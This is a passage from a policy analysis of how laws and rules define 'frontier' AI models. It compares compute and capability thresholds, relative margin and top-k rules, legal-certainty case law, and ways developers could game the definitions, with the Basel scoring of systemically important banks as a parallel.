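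The amount of compute needed to meet a cost test changes automatically, but it follows the price of computing rather than the frontier. Suppose $100 million buys 10^26 operations in the first year and the price falls by 30% a year. Three years later, the same money buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, and a model needs that much compute to be covered. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will be 64 times larger by then. The cost test would slow the growth in the number of covered models but not stop it.

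Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has neither the comparison nor the cost test.

### An export rule tied to the best open model

In January 2025, the U.S. Commerce Department went further than any of these drafters by writing a rule whose threshold could change without an amendment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the export of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) to any country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would have refused licences for most destinations by default. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries would not have needed a licence if they met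 security conditions.

The rule did not control open-weight models, which anyone can download, or any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that a hostile government or terrorist group would have no incentive to steal a closed model when it could download a better one. This differs from the argument about the supervisor's workload. The export rule would have dropped a model because controlling it no longer kept its abilities from anyone, whereas a margin rule drops a model because a competitor has built something much larger, even if criminals still have no other way to get the older model's abilities.

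The reference model was therefore the leading open model, which the bureau believed to be behind the best closed ones. The threshold of 10^26 served as a floor. The bureau did not expect controls on models below that level to work, because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. No open-weight model was known to have used that much compute in January 2025, so the exemption had no effect on the first day. Once open models caught up, a company anywhere in the world could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a better open one.

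The US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) and the Department of Energy were to determine which closed models were less powerful. An exporter could classify its own model by relying on their technical opinion or on published guidance, or ask the bureau to decide.

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the exemption in two ways. In its general explanation, a closed model is exempt if it is less powerful than the best open one. In its account of the legal note that creates the exemption, a model is exempt if it took fewer operations to train than a model would need to match the best open one on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The two tests can give different results when some developers train more efficiently than others.

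They did not stay equally efficient for long. DeepSeek published R1 a week after the rule took effect. R1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, which was released a month later, so GPT-4.5 was the less powerful model and would have been exempt under the first description. But R1 reached its level with only 3.5 × 10^24 operations, and GPT-4.5 used about a hundred times as many, so GPT-4.5 would have remained controlled under a literal reading of the second description. A more efficient open model would have raised the threshold if the agencies compared capabilities and lowered it if they counted operations, though never below 10^26 operations.

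The bureau also used the best open model to set an exemption for further training. Developers often train an open model further for their own purposes, and the bureau did not want to control every resulting model. It exempted additional training of up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the amount needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. If that amount had risen to 4 × 10^26, the allowance would have risen to 10^26.

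Neither number was ever used. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but just before that date the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It promised a replacement. There is therefore no record of how well two agencies could have kept track of the best open model, or of what exporters would have done when a different model became the best.

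### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) remarks that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

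The order contains no number and no reference model. The word "frontier" suggests a relative test, but the NSA could instead choose an absolute one, such as the ability to break into a certain kind of network without human help. More models would pass such a test every year. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the agencies must "maintain" the process as well as develop it, presumably so that it reflects the changing frontier. That may be right, but an agency can also maintain a test by replacing leaked questions without changing the pass mark.

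Coverage brings no compulsory duties, and the final order rules out any mandatory licence. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a May draft, which Trump abandoned, allowed 90 days. Coverage can also bring benefits, because the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, where appropriate, for their own defence.

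The label is not voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result, since the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, adds that developers have few ways to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order sets no standard for it.

In August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework on time and was discussing next steps with industry. It did not publish the framework, The Next Web reported, and both the benchmarks and the threshold remain classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models are covered. They also cannot tell whether that number will grow, because that depends on whether the NSA chose a relative or an absolute threshold.

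### "The most capable frontier models"

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on the same day as the order. It wants CAISI to evaluate "the most capable frontier models" before their public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise to do so. OpenAI insists that the requirement should be narrow, but the blueprint does not give a benchmark or a number of models, or specify who would choose them. OpenAI does ask for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model would need a fresh evaluation.

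The phrase could describe anything from a top-1 rule to a wide margin. If it covered only models that take the lead on Epoch's index, CAISI would evaluate about seven models a year, whereas a five-point margin would have covered about seven in August 2025 alone. Because the evaluation comes before release, someone would also have to predict where the model will rank.

OpenAI presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the foundation for its framework, so "the most capable" could mean the most capable of the models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Elsewhere it proposes periodic outside assessments for developers above "specified capability thresholds", which seems to be an absolute test. It also warns against locking today's industry structure into law, which would be a reasonable concern if Congress considered naming the leading companies.

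### Thresholds that regulators may amend

Most legislators who chose an absolute threshold expected it to go out of date and arranged for someone to revise it. The Biden administration's 2023 order set interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Department of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which it was to update regularly. Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition each year but only recommends changes, which the legislature must then enact.

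| Text | Who may change the compute number | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| Executive order of 2023 (revoked) | The Department of Commerce | Up or down |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027; the $100 million cost test only by statute | Up or down |
| SB 53 | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Up or down |
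| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the exception in the last column. Section 3(f) of this U.S. House bill lets the Under Secretary increase the compute threshold and the revenue and spending amounts that define the larger developers. The Under Secretary must review these figures at least once every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A new figure takes effect no earlier than 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

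Whether the threshold can be raised depends on risk, not on how a model ranks against others. The Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking into account cost, inflation, advances in hardware and algorithms, and the effect on the companies concerned. Training a bigger model does not make a competitor's existing model harmless, so an advance in the frontier would not by itself justify a higher threshold. The Under Secretary would need evidence that models just above 10^26 no longer present catastrophic risk, perhaps because society has learned to defend against their capabilities.

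Suppose an Under Secretary nevertheless used the power to track the frontier, setting the threshold every two years at a tenth of the largest model's compute on the day of publication. On Kumar and Manning's median assumptions, frontier compute would roughly double during the 180 days of notice. The new threshold would cover about 21 models when it took effect and about 78 two years later, just before the next one replaced it. Resetting the threshold every three months at the same margin would keep the number between 12 and 16. The long notice gives developers more time to prepare but increases the supervisor's workload.

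Critics of section 3(f) object that the threshold can never be lowered, even though the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower one. If evaluators found a catastrophic risk in a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it or others like it under the Act. Such a finding is plausible, since Epoch estimated that GPT-5, the most capable model of its day, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 operations. A mistaken increase could also be hard to undo, because the bill gives no power to reduce a threshold and it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could repeal an earlier increase.

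Other parts of the bill make this gap more serious. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model only if it was a frontier model, not if it fell below the threshold. The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A state could still regulate how people use AI, but it could not pass its own frontier law with a lower threshold.

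There are still arguments for the restriction. A small company training models below 10^26 could be sure that no official would bring it under the Act, and any decision to cover more companies would stay with Congress, though Congress might not act quickly enough. The wording may change, since Trahan was still reworking the bill at the start of December 2026.

### No top-k rule so far

None of these texts covers a set number of models or developers. OpenAI's "most capable" comes closest to a top-k rule but doesn't specify a number. Even the study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that aimed to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models proposed a compute threshold, which officials would have to keep adjusting to hold the count in that range. Top-k rules for AI exist in research, for example in Epoch's labels for its own database.

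No statute contains a margin rule with a stated width either. The phrase "match or exceed" does not specify a width, and the classified American threshold may or may not have one. The withdrawn export rule had a definite reference model and a margin of zero, but its drafters described the comparison in two ways that could give opposite results.

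## Predictability and legal certainty

A developer wants to know before training whether the law will cover the finished model, because the answer affects its budget, release date and hiring. It can work this out from its own training plan under an absolute threshold, but under a relative rule it also needs its rivals' figures, which they rarely publish. Some of those figures may not exist yet, because the comparison may take place months after training starts.

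### A nine-month training run

Suppose the law covers every model within one order of magnitude of the leader's training compute. In the ten-model example, one unit is 10^25 FLOP and Model A leads with 50 units. A developer plans a model of 10 units, a fifth of A's compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude below it. The frontier grows 4.6-fold a year, so it moves 0.5 orders of magnitude in the nine months from the start of training to release. The planned model is therefore within the margin when training starts, but at release it is 1.2 orders of magnitude below the leader and outside the margin.

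| Months since training began | Leader's compute | Cutoff | New model's distance behind the leader | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 0.70 orders of magnitude | Yes |
| 3 | 73 | 7.3 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 107 | 10.7 | 1.03 | No |
| 9 (release) | 157 | 15.7 | 1.20 | No |

The developer has to evaluate the model and publish a report on it if the law makes the comparison at the start of training, but has no obligations if the law makes it at release. If the law applied the test continuously, it would cover the model for about five and a half months and stop covering it before the model had any customers.

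The table assumes smooth growth, which a developer cannot count on. If no rival overtakes Model A in those nine months, the cutoff stays at 5 and the law covers the new model at release after all. By public estimates, something similar happened recently with Grok 4, which still had the largest known training run 14 months after its release.

The cutoff can rise but not fall, as long as past leaders stay on the list. A model that starts outside the margin therefore stays outside, unless its developer enlarges it or someone corrects the leader's figure. A model that starts within half an order of magnitude of the leader will still be inside at release if growth keeps to the trend. The outcome is uncertain mainly for models that start between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude behind, a range that covers half the margin. If models are spread evenly across the margin, about half of the developers who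 start inside it would have to guess whether their models will still be inside at release.

Under a top-k rule, a developer instead has to predict how its model will rank. On Kumar and Manning's median assumptions, about 16 models a year would enter a top-15 list, or 12 in nine months. A developer planning what would now be the tenth-largest model has to predict how many of those 12 will be larger than its own.

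A developer that wrongly assumes it is covered pays for an evaluation and a report that nobody required, while one that wrongly assumes it is exempt could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day under the House bill. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that an uncertain definition leads some companies to over-comply out of caution and others to under-comply by accident. With fines that large, most would probably choose caution. The supervisor would then receive reports on models that the drafters had meant to leave out, as it would under a wider margin.

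### Fair notice and legal certainty

American constitutional law requires fair notice, meaning that people must be able to find out what a law demands before the government punishes them for breaking it. A leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). The Commission enforces the ban on indecent broadcasts, and its 2001 guidance listed as a key factor whether a programme dwelt on or repeated offensive material. In 2002 and 2003, guests on two live Fox awards shows swore in unscripted remarks, and ABC showed about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. In 2004 the Commission announced that even a fleeting expletive could break the rules, then applied the stricter policy to these earlier broadcasts. ABC and its affiliated stations faced fines of nearly $1.24 million. The Court set the orders aside because the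 broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when the programmes aired.

The Court explained that regulated parties should know what the law requires so that they can act accordingly, and that officials need precise rules so that they don't enforce the law arbitrarily. In a distinction that matters for a margin rule, it added that a regulation is vague when it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, not just because a fact is hard to prove.

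By that standard, a margin rule with a stated metric, width, reference model and date looks fairly safe. The government could use the two companies' records to prove that the model used at least a tenth of the leader's compute on a particular day. But the developer could object that it cannot act accordingly when the decisive fact is in a rival's files. The Fox ruling does not settle this objection, because the Commission in that case had changed its standard, while a margin rule keeps the same standard but depends on a fact the developer cannot see. A court would probably have most sympathy for a developer that skipped a pre-release evaluation in good faith and was then fined because someone had revised the leader's figure.

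EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise and their effects to be foreseeable. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this principle in *Société d’investissement pour l’agriculture tropicale SA (SIAT) v État belge* (2012), a tax case that also depended on a comparison. SIAT, a Belgian company, had agreed to pay a Luxembourg holding company $2 million in commission and deducted it as a business expense. Belgian law made such deductions harder if the recipient's tax regime was "appreciably more advantageous" than Belgium's. No statute or official guidance specified how much more advantageous a regime had to be, and the tax authority decided case by case.

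The Court found that the law did not define the rule's scope precisely enough in advance. A Belgian company could not tell whether the rule would apply to a given supplier, which could deter it from using suppliers in other member states. The Court therefore treated the rule as a restriction on the freedom to provide services. *The Legal Certainty Principle as an EU Limitation for Articulating Anti-Abuse Clauses*, a Spanish commentary written that autumn, discusses the judgment as an example of legal certainty limiting national rules against tax abuse.

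SIAT could look up the baseline, the Belgian tax regime, but could not tell how large a difference from it counted. Under a margin rule, a developer knows the exact margin but not the baseline it is measured from. The EU AI Act's phrase "match or exceed" is closer to the Belgian wording because it specifies no margin, though the presumption at 10^25 FLOP gives developers a number to check.

### Rules that update themselves

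A threshold that moves every few months also has to satisfy administrative law. In the United States, Congress can set such a threshold more easily than an agency can. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) explains that a statute can adopt future versions of an outside standard. Congress did this when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book of medicines that its publisher revises.

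A federal regulation cannot do the same. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits any such reference to the approved edition and excludes later revisions. The current text in the eCFR, the Code's online version, requires the agency to state the publication's title, date and edition. A regulation covering every model within five points of the top score on Epoch's index would therefore have to name one edition of the index, and that edition would have no scores for models released later. Because this limit applies to outside publications, an agency could probably avoid it by writing a formula into the regulation itself, such as a tenth of the largest training run reported to the agency. The regulation's text would then stay the same as the largest reported run changed.

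If the agency must issue a new rule each time it changes the threshold, the new threshold may be outdated before it takes effect. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years, with averages of 18 months at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration. At a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, frontier compute increases about tenfold in 18 months and about 200-fold in three and a half years. A threshold proposed at a tenth of the leading model's compute would therefore be at about a hundredth of it if the rule took 18 months to become final.

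Agencies have nevertheless issued rules every week for decades. In *Riverbend Farms, Inc. v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered weekly limits on how many navel oranges growers in California and Arizona could ship. Before each season, an industry committee estimated the limit for every week. It met each Tuesday to update the coming week's figure, and the Secretary of Agriculture issued a rule that took effect that Friday. Companies accused of shipping too much argued that the rules were void because the Secretary had skipped the normal procedure.

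Van Arsdale and Frazier cite the case as an example of an agency bypassing that procedure, but the court allowed the agency to skip only part of it. The court accepted that the rules had to take effect at once, because a 30-day wait would have forced the Secretary to predict the weather and the market more than a month ahead. It found no good reason for failing to publish a proposed figure a few days before each meeting, or for refusing written comments. It upheld the old rules only because the error was harmless, since everyone in the trade had known for years how the system worked.

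A supervisor could run a quarterly AI threshold in much the same way, with a yearly forecast, a proposed figure before each reset and a short period for comments. It would have less justification than the Secretary for skipping the 30-day wait, because waiting would do little harm. At 4.6-fold a year, the frontier grows about 14% in a month. The court also let the Secretary rely on the committee's advice because he kept the final decision. A supervisor could likewise take compute estimates or test scores from an outside body, as long as it set the threshold itself.

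### Who may draw the line

An agency needs authority from Congress to set a moving threshold. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may delegate rulemaking power only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Van Arsdale and Frazier call this a lenient test in practice, and a statute requiring an agency to cover models within one order of magnitude of the leading model would give far more guidance than most.

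Two recent Supreme Court rulings would cause more trouble for a vaguer statute. One of them, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers thought that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, but a court deferred to the department. Today a court would choose the better reading itself. If Congress regulated "the most advanced models" without expressly telling an agency to define them, a judge could end up deciding whether the phrase covered a model with a fifth of the leader's compute.

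The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Choosing which AI models to regulate might well qualify. The same paper describes a hypothetical agency that has updated a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of AI becomes highly capable with little compute. If the agency then adds a capability test, a court might hold that Congress authorized it to change the number but not the method. A relative rule could face the same objection if the agency switched from ranking models by compute to ranking them by test scores. Congress can reduce the risk by naming both methods in the statute and saying who may choose between them.

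### Amendments and accounting under absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold gives a developer less certainty than it seems to, because regulators can often change the number. Suppose a European developer starts a nine-month training run at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the current threshold. If the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 and neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, the model could be covered before it is finished. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act gives developers more protection because its threshold can only be raised, and only with 180 days' notice. The US cyber benchmark is classified, so developers have no number to plan around.

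Older technology rules had the same problem. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration repeatedly raised the threshold to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years.

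Developers and regulators can also disagree about how much compute a model used. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in feedback on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, acknowledge open questions about who measures compute and how. They still consider compute thresholds clearer than more subjective tests, because models usually differ so much in compute that a developer knows which side of the threshold its model is on. The planned 10-unit model is an exception. It sits exactly on the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so even a little fine-tuning could decide whether it is covered. Its developer can avoid the problem by training with 9 units instead. There is no equally simple solution under a margin rule, because the cutoff depends on what the developer's rivals do.

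The size of the uncertainty differs too. Further training added about 6% to DeepSeek-V3's compute when it became R1, whereas the cutoff in the nine-month example rises threefold. Distillation leaves far more room for dispute, but under either kind of rule. A regulator normally has to amend an absolute threshold in public and give companies a chance to object, whereas a relative cutoff can move without such notice when a rival trains a larger model.

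### Fixing the cutoff in advance

Arnold and Bernardo propose to reduce uncertainty about updates by making them regular, with reviews on a known schedule, set procedures and adequate notice. For a relative rule, this means indexing the threshold and publishing each new number before it applies.

Kumar and Manning's illustration of a frontier-connected threshold works roughly this way. The regulator takes the largest model that exists at the start of a three-month period as the reference point, and the rule covers any model trained in that period that is larger or within one order of magnitude of it. But a nine-month run spans three such periods. In the example, the cutoff would be 5 in the first period, 7.3 in the second and 10.7 in the third, so the 10-unit model would be above the cutoff for six months and below it for three. The law would still have to specify which period's cutoff applies.

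The simplest approach is to use the cutoff in force when training starts and apply it to the model until release. The developer can look up the cutoff that day. The law can fix the cutoff while letting the model's own figure rise during training, so a developer that trains for longer than planned and passes the cutoff becomes covered. Coverage then depends only on the developer's decisions, as it does under an absolute threshold.

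This certainty makes the rule less current. If every run took nine months, a margin of one order of magnitude at the start of training would cover models up to 1.5 orders of magnitude behind at release. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would raise the number of new models covered each year from about 15 to about 22, so an agency able to evaluate only 15 would fall well short. Publishing each cutoff nine months before it takes effect would cause a similar lag. The Federal Reserve accepted some lag of this kind when it chose fixed coefficients for scoring the largest banks.

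A drafter could correct for the lag by setting the cutoff only half an order of magnitude below the leader at the start of training. If growth stayed on trend, the margin would widen to one order of magnitude by release, and the count would return to about 15. In the example, the cutoff would be about 16 units from the first day, so the developer of the 10-unit model would know that it was exempt. But the correction works only if the frontier keeps growing as expected. If the frontier stalled, the law would leave out models with a quarter of the leader's compute.

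The supervisor would also need a public register of cutoffs and covered models, so that a developer could prove which number applied. If the law sets the margin at one order of magnitude, anyone could multiply the published cutoff by ten to learn how much compute the largest model took, which the leading company might not want disclosed. To reveal less, the supervisor could round that compute figure to the nearest half order of magnitude before calculating the cutoff. Rounding could shift the cutoff by a factor of up to 1.8, but developers would still have a definite number, because the published cutoff would be the legal one.

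Corrections would still catch some developers by surprise, for instance when an audit shows that the leader used less compute than it had reported. A grace period would give them time to comply, but their models would remain in use without the required checks in the meantime. Grace periods would work badly with a top-k rule if the top k changes quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 17 days in the top five on Epoch's index and GPT-5.2 Pro spent 84, so with a 90-day grace period, the requirements would never have applied to either model. The law itself should state the grace period, because a regulator's promise of leniency may not be enough. In the Fox case, the Commission promised not to hold the broadcasts against Fox in future, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not cure the lack of notice, since the Commission still had the power to do so.

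A developer whose planned model falls near the line could have the right to a binding ruling before it starts training. The withdrawn export rule and the 2026 executive order both let companies ask the government how it would classify a model. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions, about 15 models a year would fall within half an order of magnitude of the cutoff, which suggests that the hypothetical agency would receive about as many requests for rulings as it has evaluations. Checking a training plan takes far less work than evaluating a model, but the agency would have to answer quickly because the developer's chips would stand idle in the meantime. It would also have to honour a mistaken ruling. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest a process for exempting models, such as one that has fallen out of use or has added nothing material to a given risk after months on the market. An exemption would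 give the developer a definite date on which its duties ended, though someone would have to examine the evidence.

These remedies work much better for compute than for capability, because a developer has no test scores until the model exists. Under a capability margin, the supervisor could still publish the cutoff score in advance, but the developer would not yet know whether its model would reach it. The law could then impose duties before release, but hardly during training. A drafter who wants developers to know from the first day whether the rules cover their model therefore has to rank models by compute, even though this ranking would have put GPT-4.5 well above GPT-5.

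## Gaming, and what the ranking of banks has shown

A developer games a rule when it escapes a duty without making its model safer. Every definition compared so far draws a line, and a developer whose model falls just above it can save the cost of evaluations, reports and audits by getting the model just below. Cohere worries that compute thresholds could reward this effort over work on the risks themselves.

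Under an absolute threshold, a developer can change only its own status. The simplest way to stay under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25. Other methods get more ability out of the same amount of training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four of them: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute for each answer. They estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for answers can usually save about 99% of the training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the European threshold, could match one trained with 5 × 10^26. But every answer needs the extra compute, so a product with millions of users would soon use more than its developer had saved in training. The method suits a company that needs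 a small number of very valuable answers, for instance in its own research.

Under an absolute threshold, these decisions do not affect competitors' status, but under a relative rule they can change the cutoff for every other developer.

### Moving the line for others

In the ten-model example, with a margin of one order of magnitude, Red's 180-unit release raises the line from 5 units to 18, so Blue's E and Green's G no longer count as frontier models. Red doesn't want to help its rivals, but the higher line also excludes its own Model F, at 9 units.

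Red would not train a huge, useless model just to exempt F. The model would need more than 90 units, which would cost over $900 million if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, as in an earlier example. Changing the figure in a report is far cheaper. Under an absolute threshold, a developer near the line has a reason to understate its compute. Under a margin rule, the leader is covered whatever it reports, so it can choose the accounting method that puts the line where it wants. If Red counted experiments and synthetic data towards Model A and reported 95 units instead of 50, the line would rise to 9.5, and F and G would no longer be covered. If Red reported 40 units, the line would fall to 4 and cover Green's Model H. Red couldn't lower the line further, because Blue's B also has 40 units and would become the reference model. A close competitor therefore limits how far a leader can lower the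 line, but only an audit limits how far the leader can raise it.

The leader can also avoid releasing its best model. Suppose Red finishes the 180-unit model but only uses it internally. If the law counts only released models, the line stays at 5, Blue and Green keep their duties for E and G, and nobody evaluates the most powerful model. But Red would lose sales, and a company seems unlikely to hold back its main product for long just to keep a rival under regulation.

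A short delay is more plausible, and it can have a large effect under an indexed threshold. If the supervisor resets the threshold every 1 January, delaying a release from 31 December to 2 January keeps the threshold at 5 for another year instead of letting it rise to 18.

Under a top-k rule, a developer that leaves the list passes its place to another developer. If Blue had trained Model E with 8 units instead of 12, Red's F would have taken fifth place in a top-5 ranking. The rule would still cover five models, but Red would pay for an evaluation that Blue had avoided. Red could respond by making F smaller. The two companies could keep shrinking their models until one of them preferred being covered to training a weaker model.

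Extra variants, by contrast, fill places that other models would have taken, as three OpenAI models did on Epoch's index in June 2025. Red could register five near-identical versions of Model A with 50 units each. They would take all five places and push out Red's own Model C along with B, D and E. Red would then undergo five almost identical evaluations, and no rival's model would be evaluated.

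Ranking models by test scores creates other ways to game the rule. A developer near the cutoff could submit its model with its reasoning effort turned down, then turn it up for customers. A leading developer could train on the test questions to raise its own score, which would lift the cutoff above its older models. Marketing encourages the second tactic but limits the first, since few companies want to publish a poor score for a product they are trying to sell.

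### Designs that weaken these incentives

| Way of gaming | Design that weakens it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The leader over- or understates its compute | One accounting method with audits; measuring from the middle of the top five models | The supervisor needs figures for more models |
| A release timed around a reset | Averaging the leader's compute over the whole period | The line lags further behind the frontier |
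| A flagship kept for internal use | Counting internal models | Outsiders cannot check the reference model |
| Variants that fill places | One place per developer | A company could split itself up, unless the law counts whole corporate groups |
| A model held just below the line | Duties that increase in several steps | Each step creates a smaller line to stay below |

Measuring from the median of the top five models would help against several of these. In the example, the third-largest model has 30 units before Red's 180-unit release and 40 afterwards. A line set at a tenth of that size rises only from 3 to 4, while a line set at a tenth of the leader's size rises from 5 to 18. The drafter would have to choose a narrower margin to cover the same number of models, and a group of companies that all moved at the same time could still shift the line.

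Averaging greatly reduces the effect of small changes in a model's date. If the supervisor averages the leader's daily compute over a year, delaying the 180-unit model by one week lowers the average by 2.5 units (130 ÷ 52) and the cutoff by 0.25 units. With a single reset date, the same delay can lower the cutoff by 13 units.

AI developers have not yet had a margin or top-k rule to game. But bank supervisors have scored the world's largest banks against each other for more than a decade, and researchers have had access to the banks' figures.

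### How the Basel score works

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is one whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, developed a method for identifying these banks in 2011. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, publishes a list based on that method every November. Banks on the list must fund more of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

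The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, activity across borders, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. Each category contains one to four indicators, such as loans to other banks or payments processed. Under the Committee's rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a supervisor divides a bank's amount for each indicator by the total for all banks in the sample and multiplies by 10,000 to get the bank's share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The final score is a weighted average of these shares.

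The sample contains around 80 of the largest banks. A bank that scores at least 130 basis points becomes a G-SIB (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021, *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*). Scores from 130 to 229 form the first bucket, where a bank needs extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure of its loans and investments that counts riskier ones more heavily. Each further bucket spans 100 points and adds half a percentage point up to the fourth bucket, and a full point above it.

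The following example uses a single indicator, size, and a bank whose own business doesn't change.

| | Bank X | Whole sample | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | €1.25 trillion | €100 trillion | 125 |
| After every other bank shrinks by 5% | €1.25 trillion | €95.06 trillion | 131 |

On this one indicator, Bank X crosses the cutoff because its competitors got smaller. The same can happen when a competitor corrects an error because, as BIS points out, new figures from one bank change the total and therefore every bank's score. In practice, differences between the data banks disclose and the data used in the calculation have typically been too small to move any bank to another bucket.

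This relative rule differs from margin and top-k rules because it covers a bank based on its share of a total. The shares add up to 10,000 points, so no more than 76 banks could ever reach 130. A legislature could do the same for AI by covering every model with at least 5% of the training compute in a defined sample. Such a rule could never cover more than 20 models, and adding a few tiny models to the sample would hardly affect it. The ten example models add up to 174 units, so the line would be at 8.7 units and the rule would cover A to F. After Red's 180-unit release, the line would roughly double to 17.7 units and the rule would cover five models. A line measured from the leader would rise 3.6-fold.

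### A steady number of banks

The first list, in 2011, had 29 banks. By 2015 the number was 30, according to Wikipedia's *List of systemically important banks*. In 2023 one bank joined and two left, and Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that the same 29 have been on the list ever since. The number has stayed about the same even though most of the indicators have increased significantly in money terms since 2013, according to a ten-year review of the framework by Jiron, Naunheim and colleagues. If the Committee had set a fixed threshold in euros, growth alone would probably have carried more banks over it.

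Banks also move little within the list. The Financial Stability Board (2025) moved Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China to higher buckets and Deutsche Bank to a lower one. A year later, BNP Paribas moved to a higher bucket, MUFG of Japan moved to a lower one, and the other 27 banks stayed in the same buckets. Five bucket changes in two years is slow compared with the turnover on Epoch's index.

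### Smaller banks on 31 December

Most of the Basel indicators record a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. In the version of the score that Garcia and colleagues describe, ten of the twelve indicators did so, and they made up nearly 87% of the score. A bank can therefore reduce its score by shrinking for a few days, for example by letting short-term loans to other banks run out before the reporting date and lending again in January. Supervisors call this window dressing.

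The reward for a lower score is large. The 13 banks that Garcia and colleagues identified as benefiting from lower year-end scores needed over €31 billion less capital in total, an average of about €2.4 billion each. Capital is usually a more expensive source of money than borrowing, although a bank doesn't spend it as it would a fee.

*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) was one of the first studies to test whether the G-SIB rules encouraged window dressing. It used quarterly supervisory data on 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each bank's score would have been at other times of the year. Eight of the banks were G-SIBs, 14 others had to report figures for the G-SIB exercise, and 75 took no part in it. Those 75 served as a comparison group, because banks have other reasons to look small in December, such as national bank levies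 that also depend on year-end figures.

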